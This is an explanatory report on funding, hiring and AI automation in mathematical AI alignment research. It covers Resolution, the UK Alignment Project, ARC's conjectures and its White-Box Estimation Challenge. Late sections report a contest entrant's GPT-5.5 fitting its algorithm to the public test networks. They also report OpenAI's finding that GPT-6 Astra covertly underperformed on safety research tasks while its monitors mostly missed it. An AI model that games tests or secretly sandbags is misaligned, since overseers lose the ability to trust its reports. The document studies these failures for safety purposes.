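RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit whose founders have experience, in cryptography and other fields, of turning vague concepts into precise definitions and working mechanisms. They want to do the same for AI safety, and to prove which guarantees are possible and which are not. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent because cryptographers have defined similarly elusive concepts, for example what it means for a secret message to reveal nothing to an eavesdropper. But an eavesdropper's goal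 of reading the message is easier to specify than the goals of a badly aligned model, which could be almost anything.

### Whether a few dozen people can matter

Theorists can fairly say, in response to these small numbers, that theory has never needed many people. Singular learning theory grew out of the work of one man, Sumio Watanabe, and Timaeus's measurements still depend on it. Once a theorem is proved, anyone can use it. A theoretical agenda with five people can succeed if one of them has the right idea, whereas five people may be too few to build the software an experimental programme needs.

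The new institutions are also large compared with the existing field. If MAISI fills its 30 places, it will have more mathematicians than the 21 theorists identified in the 2025 headcount. If Resolution reaches 40 people, the bottom of its target, and half of them do theory, that would add another 20. Together, the two organisations could double or triple the number of theorists within two years.

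Thirty visitors working for a semester of about four months supply as much work as ten full-time staff do in a year, and they will spend much of that time learning. The value of MAISI will depend on how many continue afterwards, either in new jobs or by changing what they study at their universities.

Small groups are also fragile. The headcount's agent foundations category lost 10 people when MIRI closed its research effort, and 8 remain. Few people know each programme well enough to find its mistakes. The most detailed criticism of ARC's agenda came from Matolcsi, who had worked there, and a programme with four researchers may not produce many critics like him.

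Theorists create work for engineers too. Singular learning theory became useful for studying large models only when people wrote samplers that could run on them, and Timaeus expects engineering to become more important as it automates its research. Its April 2026 advertisement described three kinds of scientist it might hire, and all but the theorist had to work in PyTorch. If Timaeus is typical, an organisation that succeeds with mathematics will soon need more people who can program.

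## Who pays for mathematical alignment research, and for how long

Most of the new jobs for mathematicians depend on grants. The largest grant so far went to Resolution and comes entirely from one philanthropic funder. The main public fund for similar research, the UK's Alignment Project, paid for 60 projects in its first round and has not opened a second.

### How two teams became Resolution

Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent, a name it later dropped. A London verification start-up also uses that name. Three of Resolution's seven founders, Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus. Researchers from both organisations joined them.

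The two groups had already worked together, and their approaches complemented each other. Resolution explained at its launch that singular learning theory might show developers when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight could help with that, but nobody can tell how well it will work without knowing what rules of thumb a model is likely to learn.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the first research areas would be learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the clusters of traits that models pick up from human writing), agent foundations and philosophy. Each area is to have a director who controls research and hiring and reports to Irving. The list can change depending on which directors Resolution finds, so it is hard to predict which kinds of mathematician it will want to hire.

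The founders gave two practical reasons for building one large organisation instead of several small ones. First, ideas spread faster within one organisation. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will have only about six exchanges. Second, AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with outsiders who lack good security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. It is also easier to make a large donation to a large organisation.

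They could have had money, security and access to models by joining an AI company. One reason they didn't was that, as they wrote, "We might need to yell" if their research showed that alignment is very hard.

### What $160 million buys

Resolution first hoped to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving offered $160 million six weeks after their first conversation. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs.

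This is a huge sum by the field's earlier standards. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. It was the largest philanthropic funder in the area. Resolution's base grant alone is nine times as much. (Transformer also disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its own main funder.)

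Resolution will spend the money on people and computing. It pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally do, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. The computing budget covers AI models for reasoning, and graphics processors for small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs. Resolution will pass on a small part of the base grant to other alignment researchers and to services that the whole field uses.

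The announcement gives no end date and doesn't divide the money between salaries and computing, so any estimate of how long the grant will last is rough. Suppose Resolution has 60 staff, the middle of its target of 40 to 80, and each costs $400,000 a year including overheads. Staff would then cost $24 million a year, and the base grant would last four and a half years if Resolution bought no computing. If computing cost as much as the staff, the base grant would last two and a quarter years, and the conditional money would add about one more. The real figures could differ a lot, but the grant looks like enough to fund several years of work, not a researcher's whole career.

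Resolution's founders said at launch that if they could show progress on many lines of research at once, they would try to raise at least a billion dollars, ten times their original target.

### The Alignment Project's first 60 grants

Before they left UK AISI, some of Resolution's founders had tried funding theory differently, through the Alignment Project, which gave grants to researchers who mostly stayed where they were. In an August 2025 post on a message board for users of the proof language Lean, Irving (2025) said a core theme of the project was increasing the number of experts in complexity theory, software verification and learning dynamics (including the algebraic geometry that Timaeus uses) who work on safety. He particularly wanted people who had not worked on safety before.

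UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or about one in 13 of all applications. The fund grew from just over £15 million in July 2025 to £27 million by February 2026, an average of £450,000 per project. If a postdoctoral researcher costs a university roughly £100,000 a year, an average grant could pay for two for a little over two years.

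Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the fund's eleven research areas from most theoretical to most empirical. The first six, all mainly mathematical, are cryptography and information theory, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, and guarantees in reinforcement learning. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, for example, the Alignment Project asked for formal guarantees and impossibility results for scalable oversight.

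If the grants were spread evenly over the areas, about 33 of the 60 would be mathematical. But UK AISI assessed proposals on qualities such as relevance and feasibility, and its announcement doesn't list the number of winners from each field, so the true number could be well above or below 33.

Some of the winners are clearly doing mathematics. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy plans to formulate a general model of how a training process can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to the university's department of management science and engineering. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying mechanism design, the mathematics of rules and incentives. One of their subjects is memory, because a developer can make an AI forget its earlier tasks, which an employer can't do to a worker. An AI without those memories may be unable to tell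 whether it is still earning people's trust or already has enough of it to exploit.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, have a project closer to physics. Ordinary gradient descent is like a ball rolling through mud, which stops in whichever hollow it reaches. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving. If its path is chaotic enough, a formula gives the share of time it spends in each region of the landscape. Singular learning theorists still can't prove which solutions gradient descent tends to reach. Silverstein and Ganguli propose to use a training method for which this is known from the start. They will test whether this lets them steer a network towards a complex, aligned solution instead of a simpler, misaligned one.

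### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 UK AISI announced that applications for the next round would open that summer. A notice on the Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* repeated this in March. By August UK AISI said that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

The notice gives no reason, but between March and August the institute had lost some of the people who ran the fund. Holness-Tofts, who had led its strategy and operations, and Irving, the institute's chief scientist, both left to co-found Resolution. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left because his partner is better off in the United States. A government programme can depend on a handful of specialists who can judge the proposals, even though government money is supposed to be steadier than philanthropy.

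This was a loss for mathematicians who want to try alignment research while keeping a university post. Resolution's $160 million is several times the Alignment Project's funding, but it pays mainly for one organisation's staff and computers. Irving says the team at UK AISI was betting on building up the field, while Resolution is "sort of pivoting more to the machines".

### Salaries, computers and the sources of both

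Some of the support AI companies offer is computing credit, which doesn't pay a salary and so can help only mathematicians who already have one. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's training service, for safety research on models with public weights. By contrast, a 2025 grant recorded in Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* gives $1.65 million over three years to research led by Scott Aaronson on complexity theory and AI safety.

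| Programme | Who provides the money | What it pays for | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | Staff, computing and some grants to others | $52 million of $160 million is conditional |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Research projects, with computing offered separately | One round |
| Safeguarded AI | UK government, through ARIA | Outside research teams, including their computing | Ends in late 2027 |
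| Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) | Coefficient Giving (first $10 million) | Visits by mathematics faculty | One semester per visit |
| Aaronson's research at Austin | Coefficient Giving | A university research group | Three years from May 2025 |
| Thinking Machines' grants | The company | Computing credits | $50,000 per project |

ARIA's programme is the only one in the table funded entirely with public money. The Alignment Project has government backers in Britain, Canada and Australia, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back it. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the project's total funding and nearly half of the £12 million added in February.

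OpenAI relies on experiments but also pays outsiders to do theory. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that much useful research doesn't need a company's models or computers, so the companies have no advantage in it. It also argues that today's dominant methods might not scale as expected, in which case the world would need foundational work that had not relied on them. The grant is in effect a hedge against the failure of OpenAI's own approach. OpenAI says the grant does not influence which projects are selected.

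### Why the money could last

The best reason for optimism is that philanthropy connected with AI is becoming much larger. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since completed its listing. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs.

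Funding alignment theory would take very little of this money. One-thousandth of the $40 billion, or $40 million, would cover a year of Resolution's salaries, as calculated above, and leave $16 million for computing.

Most of the new money will go elsewhere, though. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) explained a commitment to global health by saying that Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures were speeding up their spending because they expected large increases in philanthropy. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The announcement is good evidence that Coefficient Giving can spend billions, but it doesn't commit any money to theorists.

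New organisations are also giving funders more places to put their money. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the nonprofit RESI in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to do so. RESI wants to involve mathematicians, among others, and plans an active visitor programme. It accepts donations from the public through a fundraising page hosted by the Edward Charles Foundation. Goldwasser also advises the Alignment Project, so she is helping to shape both public and private efforts.

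Several governments have funded alignment research, and they have reasons to continue that don't depend on a donor's wealth. If AI agents keep causing trouble on government websites and in company networks, ministers will find it hard to argue that the problem has gone away. But they may prefer to pay for testing and security, as ARIA did when it moved its applications to cybersecurity.

### One funder, and one industry behind it

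Coefficient Giving pays for Resolution, MAISI's start and Aaronson's grant. It also funds experimental work: Stan reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The funder therefore isn't relying on theory alone, and if experiments produced better results than theorems for a few years, it could move its money to them without changing its goals.

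Resolution wants to raise later funds from a mixture of sources, of which it names two, the OpenAI Foundation and donors made rich by Anthropic's listing. Both depend on the value of AI companies, as do several of the older donors to some extent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants come from Jaan Tallinn, in some cases jointly with Moskovitz, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round. Coefficient Giving also has AI investments, and according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, it has promised some of the proceeds for malaria nets.

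In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), a co-founder of the grant platform Manifund, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily tied to AI. A donor with half of their wealth in AI shares would lose 40% of their total wealth if those shares fell by 80%. Shares in AI companies had already fallen sharply in autumn 2026.

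A crash would probably not stop Resolution's salaries immediately, because Coefficient Giving has already committed the base grant, but it would put renewal at risk. Resolution expects to reach its full size by mid-2028, Aaronson's grant runs out at about the same time, and ARIA's programme will have ended a few months earlier. Many theorists could be looking for money in the same year, from donors who had all lost money in the crash.

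Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is a reasonable answer for someone concerned only with the danger from AI, but less comforting for a mathematician who has given up tenure, as Murfet did. Universities can usually keep a professor through a recession, while a nonprofit with one funder may not be able to keep its researchers.

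Resolution stayed outside the AI companies so that it could speak freely if it found alignment to be very hard. If its next billion dollars came from people whose wealth was mostly Anthropic or OpenAI shares, publishing that finding could make its donors poorer. Donors who give because they fear AI might welcome the warning anyway, but it would be easier for Resolution to publish it if its funder had no stake in the companies.

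### A shortage of people to spend it on

Experienced researchers are currently scarcer than money. Resolution's founders wrote that one obstacle to spending the available money is a shortage of people experienced enough to help start an organisation. Coefficient Giving evidently has the same difficulty, since its *Project Tailwind* is a public call for founders of ambitious safety initiatives. At UK AISI, Irving found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones.

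The shortage directly affects Resolution's budget, because part of the $52 million depends on successful hiring. This gives Resolution a strong reason to recruit people who already work on alignment. Hiring them adds less to the field than the size of Resolution's payroll would suggest, because a theorist who moves from ARC to Resolution doesn't change the total number of theorists.

In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, for example, Jeremy Gillen announced that the team's first members are himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and that they will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old team, where Demski and Garrabrant worked for years. The money has kept this line of research going after MIRI gave it up, but it has not brought in five new mathematicians. Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives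 soon, and considers efforts to delay superintelligence a higher priority in general.

Resolution's plan not to take on people who need substantial mentorship could prolong the shortage, since its experienced recruits might otherwise have taught beginners. Its founders called the effect on beginners unwelcome and asked for ideas, such as postdoc-like positions for young researchers with their own agendas. Gillen's team has since said it will hire interns and junior researchers after more experienced people, so the policy is less strict than it first seemed.

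Other organisations may fill some of the gap. RESI has promised to support its junior researchers' careers and ensure they get credit for their work. Holness-Tofts now mentors people at MATS who want to found organisations or build the field. But the Alignment Project, which has no second round, was particularly well suited to training beginners because professors with grants can hire doctoral students and postdocs.

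Resolution's choice is easier to understand given its founders' forecasts. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he hopes it will take longer. A doctorate in mathematics usually takes at least three years, and a new graduate then needs time to learn the open problems in alignment, so a student who starts now will finish too late to help if Irving is right. But he accepts that he could be wrong by ten years. In that case the field will need successors to the few dozen people it has now, and someone will have to pay for their training even while superintelligence seems too close for the training to be worthwhile.

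## Whether AI will do the mathematics itself

By the time a student starting a mathematics doctorate now finishes it, AI may do most of what the degree taught. In 2026 AI overtook people at solving open mathematical problems. In September OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 solutions among the 100 most-discussed open problems in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

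Few of these results were lucky finds of a single counterexample. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite tricks in two solutions that OpenAI released on 6 October. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. OpenAI's model had used it on two problems that he thought could not be more different, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

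### When a proof costs $200

In August OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems. According to its statement, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the computing used to find the solutions would cost customers roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. If proofs at that price become normal, employers will have little reason to pay someone $200,000 a year to look for them, and alignment organisations will need only a few people, mainly to pose the problems.

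The $200 figure may be misleading. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, point out that one cannot tell from the successes alone how many attempts failed, or how much computing and human guidance went into them. But Resolution has already shown that AI can contribute to alignment theory by publishing, in October 2026, a computer-checked Lean version of Hironaka's proof, on which Watanabe's theorem depends.

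In *Import AI 478*, Clark (2026) describes how it was done. One researcher worked with AI agents on two plans, a short one that people could follow and a 112-page one that split the proof into very small steps. An AI agent then managed other agents, which worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project was on course. They produced about 600,000 lines in about a week for an estimated $135,000, close to a year's salary for a scientist at Timaeus. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

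No mathematician lost a job to this project, because hardly anyone would have paid people to do it. Clark observes that such work used to be too expensive and slow for a start-up to plan around. Still, an organisation that can do this work with one researcher may not want ten.

### A conjecture that ARC lost to AI

AI has already overtaken some of ARC's work. ARC's matching sampling principle still lacked a formal definition of "mechanistic", and ARC hoped to avoid this problem with a stronger conjecture that it could state exactly.

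The expected squared error of sampling is σ²/N after N samples, where σ² is the variance of the output. Add up these errors for budgets of one sample, two samples, three samples and so on, and the total is

σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

This total grows without limit. If an estimator's error shrinks slightly faster, for example like σ²/(N(log N)²) for large N, the total is finite. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator with a finite total. If so, researchers might have found mechanistic estimators just by searching for estimators with finite totals. AI systems are much better at working with a formal property like this than with an informal one.

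On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture was very likely false. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, and ARC had confirmed the counterexample in Lean. The researchers had been working on the topic for around six months and were about to release their paper. The work had taken about a person-year in total. They called this effort a strategic mistake that they could have foreseen, because AI systems were likely to be able to solve such a formal problem soon anyway. ARC is now putting more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

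The model did better at the mathematics that ARC had been hiring people to do, but ARC's researchers still had to work out what the counterexample meant. They decided that it was a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording, but only slightly bad news for the matching sampling principle. They also knew that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples evenly instead of choosing them at random, often have a finite total even though they are not mechanistic. So even a proof of the conjecture would not have made a finite total a reliable sign that a method was mechanistic, which was the property ARC wanted.

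### Who decides what is worth proving

A proof checker can't catch a mismatch between a theorem and its purpose. If ARC had asked an AI to prove the first version of its matching sampling principle, the AI could have used the loophole in it, and Lean would have accepted the proof.

Cheap proofs could therefore create work for people who can judge them. Suppose an organisation buys 100 proofs a week at $200 each, and a mathematician takes two days to decide whether a theorem is informative about real AI systems. The organisation would spend $20,000 a week on computing and need 40 mathematicians to keep up. In practice it would ask for fewer proofs or have AI discard most of them first, but somebody would still have to decide which kinds of theorem to keep.

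Resolution thinks theory suits automation better than experiments do, because proofs give researchers a better way to choose among the many directions AI could explore. It says "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". This is plausible when a theorem's assumptions are close to the truth, but a thousand experiments on real models may be more useful than a proof about a model that nobody uses.

Some mathematicians make a similar but broader argument. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Tao has also warned that good open problems may run out. Anyone can invent a problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most invented problems teach nobody anything. He compares this to a region surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water.

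Alignment, by contrast, has plenty of important questions, but few are stated precisely enough for an AI to try to solve. A mathematician who could turn a vague one into a good conjecture would therefore be very valuable.

Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT expect society to need mathematicians to formulate and prioritise questions even if AI becomes so good at research that human help makes little difference. They list AI safety among the promising areas for mathematicians to work in. They concede that AI may eventually choose questions better too, but argue that mathematics exists to expand human understanding. This is a good reason for a university to employ mathematicians, but it matters less to a safety organisation, which needs people to understand a guarantee only so that they know when to trust it.

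AI is also getting better at making its results digestible. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At one line a second, a person would need about 201 days to read the first version and about 21 hours to read the second. A shorter proof isn't necessarily more enlightening, but people had expected to do much of this tidying themselves.

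In May 2026, some advocates of theory predicted nearly superhuman mathematical AI by early 2027. They argued that AI was improving much faster at mathematics than at AI research, so for a while people's ability to verify what AI systems do might grow faster than the systems' capabilities. Taking advantage of this period would require tools for writing specifications, and organisations able to turn more than $100 million of computing into mathematics that matters for safety. The advocates thought that essentially nobody was building either.

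The mathematical half of that prediction came true early, but the other half is less certain because AI research is also speeding up. Clark reports that one researcher at the start-up Mirendil trained a decent coding model in three and a half months, a job he thinks would, a year earlier, have needed a team of at least ten. If the two kinds of progress keep pace with each other, the opportunity may be very brief.

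### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC has run an experiment to test how far AI can get with alignment mathematics when the problem has a clear score. In June 2026 it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests. Entrants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a random MLP, the plain kind of network ARC had used to test cumulant propagation. The algorithm must estimate the average output of each of the 256 neurons in the last layer over normally distributed inputs. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

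In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they found helpful, and gave this as one reason for holding the contest. They weren't sure whether they would learn anything general from strong entries that AI had mostly written, but thought the experiment worth trying.

An algorithm's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses. This share has a minimum, so that inaccurate methods that use very little computing don't win. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the number of layers from 8 to 32 and set the budget at 272 billion operations, enough to run such a network on about 65,000 inputs. The organisers used about 15,000 times as much computing for the reference answers. Prizes totalled $50,000 for Phase 1 and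 $100,000 for Phase 2. In each phase, a fifth was for the best algorithmic contribution and the rest for the best scores.

The best methods published after Phase 1 relied on sampling, although ARC had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the entrants' write-ups, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order cumulant method fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32. The fourth-order method ran out of memory. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated averages, and later layers neither shrink nor enlarge it, so the errors accumulate. ARC already knew that depth was its method's main weakness, and the contest showed how severe it was.

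The better entries used cleverer sampling methods. If you double the input to one of these networks, the output doubles too, so an exact formula can account for the input's length and only its direction needs to be sampled. Two teams independently chose the same 66,048 directions, which form a highly symmetrical pattern. Natasha Stewart and Yangxinyu Xie instead sorted the neurons into almost always off, almost always on, and uncertain, and used their samples on the uncertain ones. Their error of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ was the lowest of any published method. Several teams used mechanistic estimates in a supporting role, and one reduced its error by a factor of about 2.4 by using them to correct its sampler.

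The leaders had errors around a hundred times lower still, but they published nothing. Their results were so close to the reference answers that they may have been matching random noise in those answers rather than the true averages. For the Phase 2 prizes, AIcrowd planned to run the final entries on new, unseen networks, which would help show whether they were matching the noise or the averages.

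One entrant wrote that language models had done almost all of the work on a Phase 1 entry, including the research, the ideas and the experiments. The entrant began by telling GPT-5.5 to improve ARC's third-order method, and later had Anthropic's Fable direct a group of GPT agents. They left a list of 69 rejected ideas, with the measurements that ruled out each one. When the score suddenly improved at one stage, a second model investigated and found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the algorithm to the public test networks. Three of the scripts that summarised the tests also contained a statistical mistake, which reversed at least one verdict.

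Another entrant, whose AI tools had also done most of the work, admitted in a reply to the census, "I was kind of worthless this phase 1". The entrant thought that understanding better what the concepts meant physically might have helped them come up with new ideas, instead of asking the AI to try all 200 of its own.

These entries show that people can direct a lot of respectable mathematical research without being able to do it themselves. The research was also cheap for ARC, since the contest's prizes add up to the lowest annual salary in ARC's 2023 advertisement for researchers. But ARC ultimately needs an idea that carries over from random networks to trained ones. The score doesn't measure whether an idea does that, and the big prizes gave the leaders a reason to keep their methods secret.

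### What a proof checker would miss

The entrant caught GPT-5.5 because its improvement in the score looked suspicious, but much of alignment theory has no score. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's flawed judgment lets its errors through. Choosing a definition of safe behaviour is one such task. If the definition leaves out an important situation, every theorem that follows from it can be correct while the guarantee is worthless, and a company relying on that guarantee might release a dangerous model.

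Automation looks much more promising where researchers can measure the fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help. Eight hours is a short time for research, but the result suggests that experimental alignment work may be at least as easy to automate as theory.

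OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, gives a different reason for caution. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when it framed the work as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause of the gap in Astra.

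These were coding tasks, and there is no evidence yet that models hold back in the same way on mathematics. If they did, a proof checker would still reject faulty proofs, but it would have nothing to check when a model reported that it had tried and found no proof. With the same gap as in OpenAI's tests, 100 attempts would produce 10 proofs instead of 16, and the other six problems would look hard. People might then abandon good lines of research, especially if they came to depend on long lists of failed ideas like the one from the ARC contest. They would have very little chance of noticing that a model had held back unless they were mathematicians who could work on the problem independently.

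### Young mathematicians think about leaving

Even if demand in alignment doesn't grow, the supply of mathematicians probably will. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October. About 85% were graduate students, most worked in pure mathematics, and most were in the United States. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had decreased over the previous couple of months.

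Brandenberger and colleagues, all at MIT, warn against treating the survey as rigorous data. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. The question also did not distinguish someone whose chance of staying had fallen from 90% to 85% from someone who had decided to leave. But almost all the answers arrived before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, so a later survey might have found more pessimism.

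In the written answers, one respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 of AI computing for a professor, and had no faith that the administrator would choose well. Another thought it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand for mathematicians, because more would be needed to keep up with it. A third was considering a move into AI safety, but only after becoming worried enough about existential risk and believing the move could make a difference.

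The 69.9% is about 186 people from nearly 60 institutions, while the 2025 headcount of AI safety included only about 21 theorists. If one in ten of the 186 moved into alignment theory, they would almost double the number of theorists. Many more mathematicians never saw the survey. But most of these mathematicians would be beginners, whom Resolution does not plan to hire in large numbers. Organisations such as ARC could become much more selective without creating any new posts.

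Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, expects a shortage of people instead. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) argues that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, so people will have to steer AI in every field. He expects each point of control, from banking to drinking water, to need an expert in charge, and far more of these jobs to exist than people to fill them. He thinks AI companies will have to slow down to the pace of these overseers, or disasters will force them to.

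Loh may be right that the world needs these experts, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay to employ them. A bank that trusts its AI can leave the post empty until something goes wrong. His argument also covers every kind of expertise, and most of the jobs would go to people who know about banks or water rather than to number theorists.

### Whether to join an AI company

The AI companies can offer mathematicians high pay and the strongest models. In the forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician complains that some of the best people in the field are joining OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk [the risk of human extinction] for five minutes". The writer mainly wants to persuade mathematicians not to help the companies build AI faster, and would see getting them to work on alignment as a bonus. By talking to colleagues and students, the writer has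 persuaded about 20 people that the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5%.

The discussion that followed showed why this choice is hard for a mathematician. One participant said that joining a company would be more reasonable if the main danger were misuse of AI rather than AI itself. Others suggested ARC, Resolution, the foundations that ARIA funds, or Vanessa Kosoy's research. A former alignment researcher doubted that anyone could direct mathematicians to the parts of the problem that matter, because those parts require living with unresolved questions for years. They thought that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution, and recommended working on increasing human intelligence instead. A working mathematician agreed with another commenter that many of the problems are badly defined or too hard.

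Tsimerman went to OpenAI because he thought a laboratory was the best place to work on safety, and access to unreleased models is a good reason to think so. But ARC used one of those models to refute its conjecture without any of its researchers joining the company. OpenAI can withdraw such help at any time, so the arrangement is less secure than a job there, but it leaves ARC free to choose its own questions. A mathematician hired to improve the mathematical ability of OpenAI's models has less of that freedom. The work would help alignment theorists who use the models, but it might also speed up the development of the systems they are worried about.

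In the same discussion, Lionel Levine announced an online collection of open problems in AI safety for mathematicians who would rather stay at a university. The collection covers eight research agendas in more than 100 pages. Claude and GPT generated the problems while he was writing his invitation to mathematicians, so AI is already posing some of the questions itself, a job that Etingof and Gerovitch hoped would keep mathematicians employed. Levine calls the collection very much a work in progress and has asked for suggestions to improve it.
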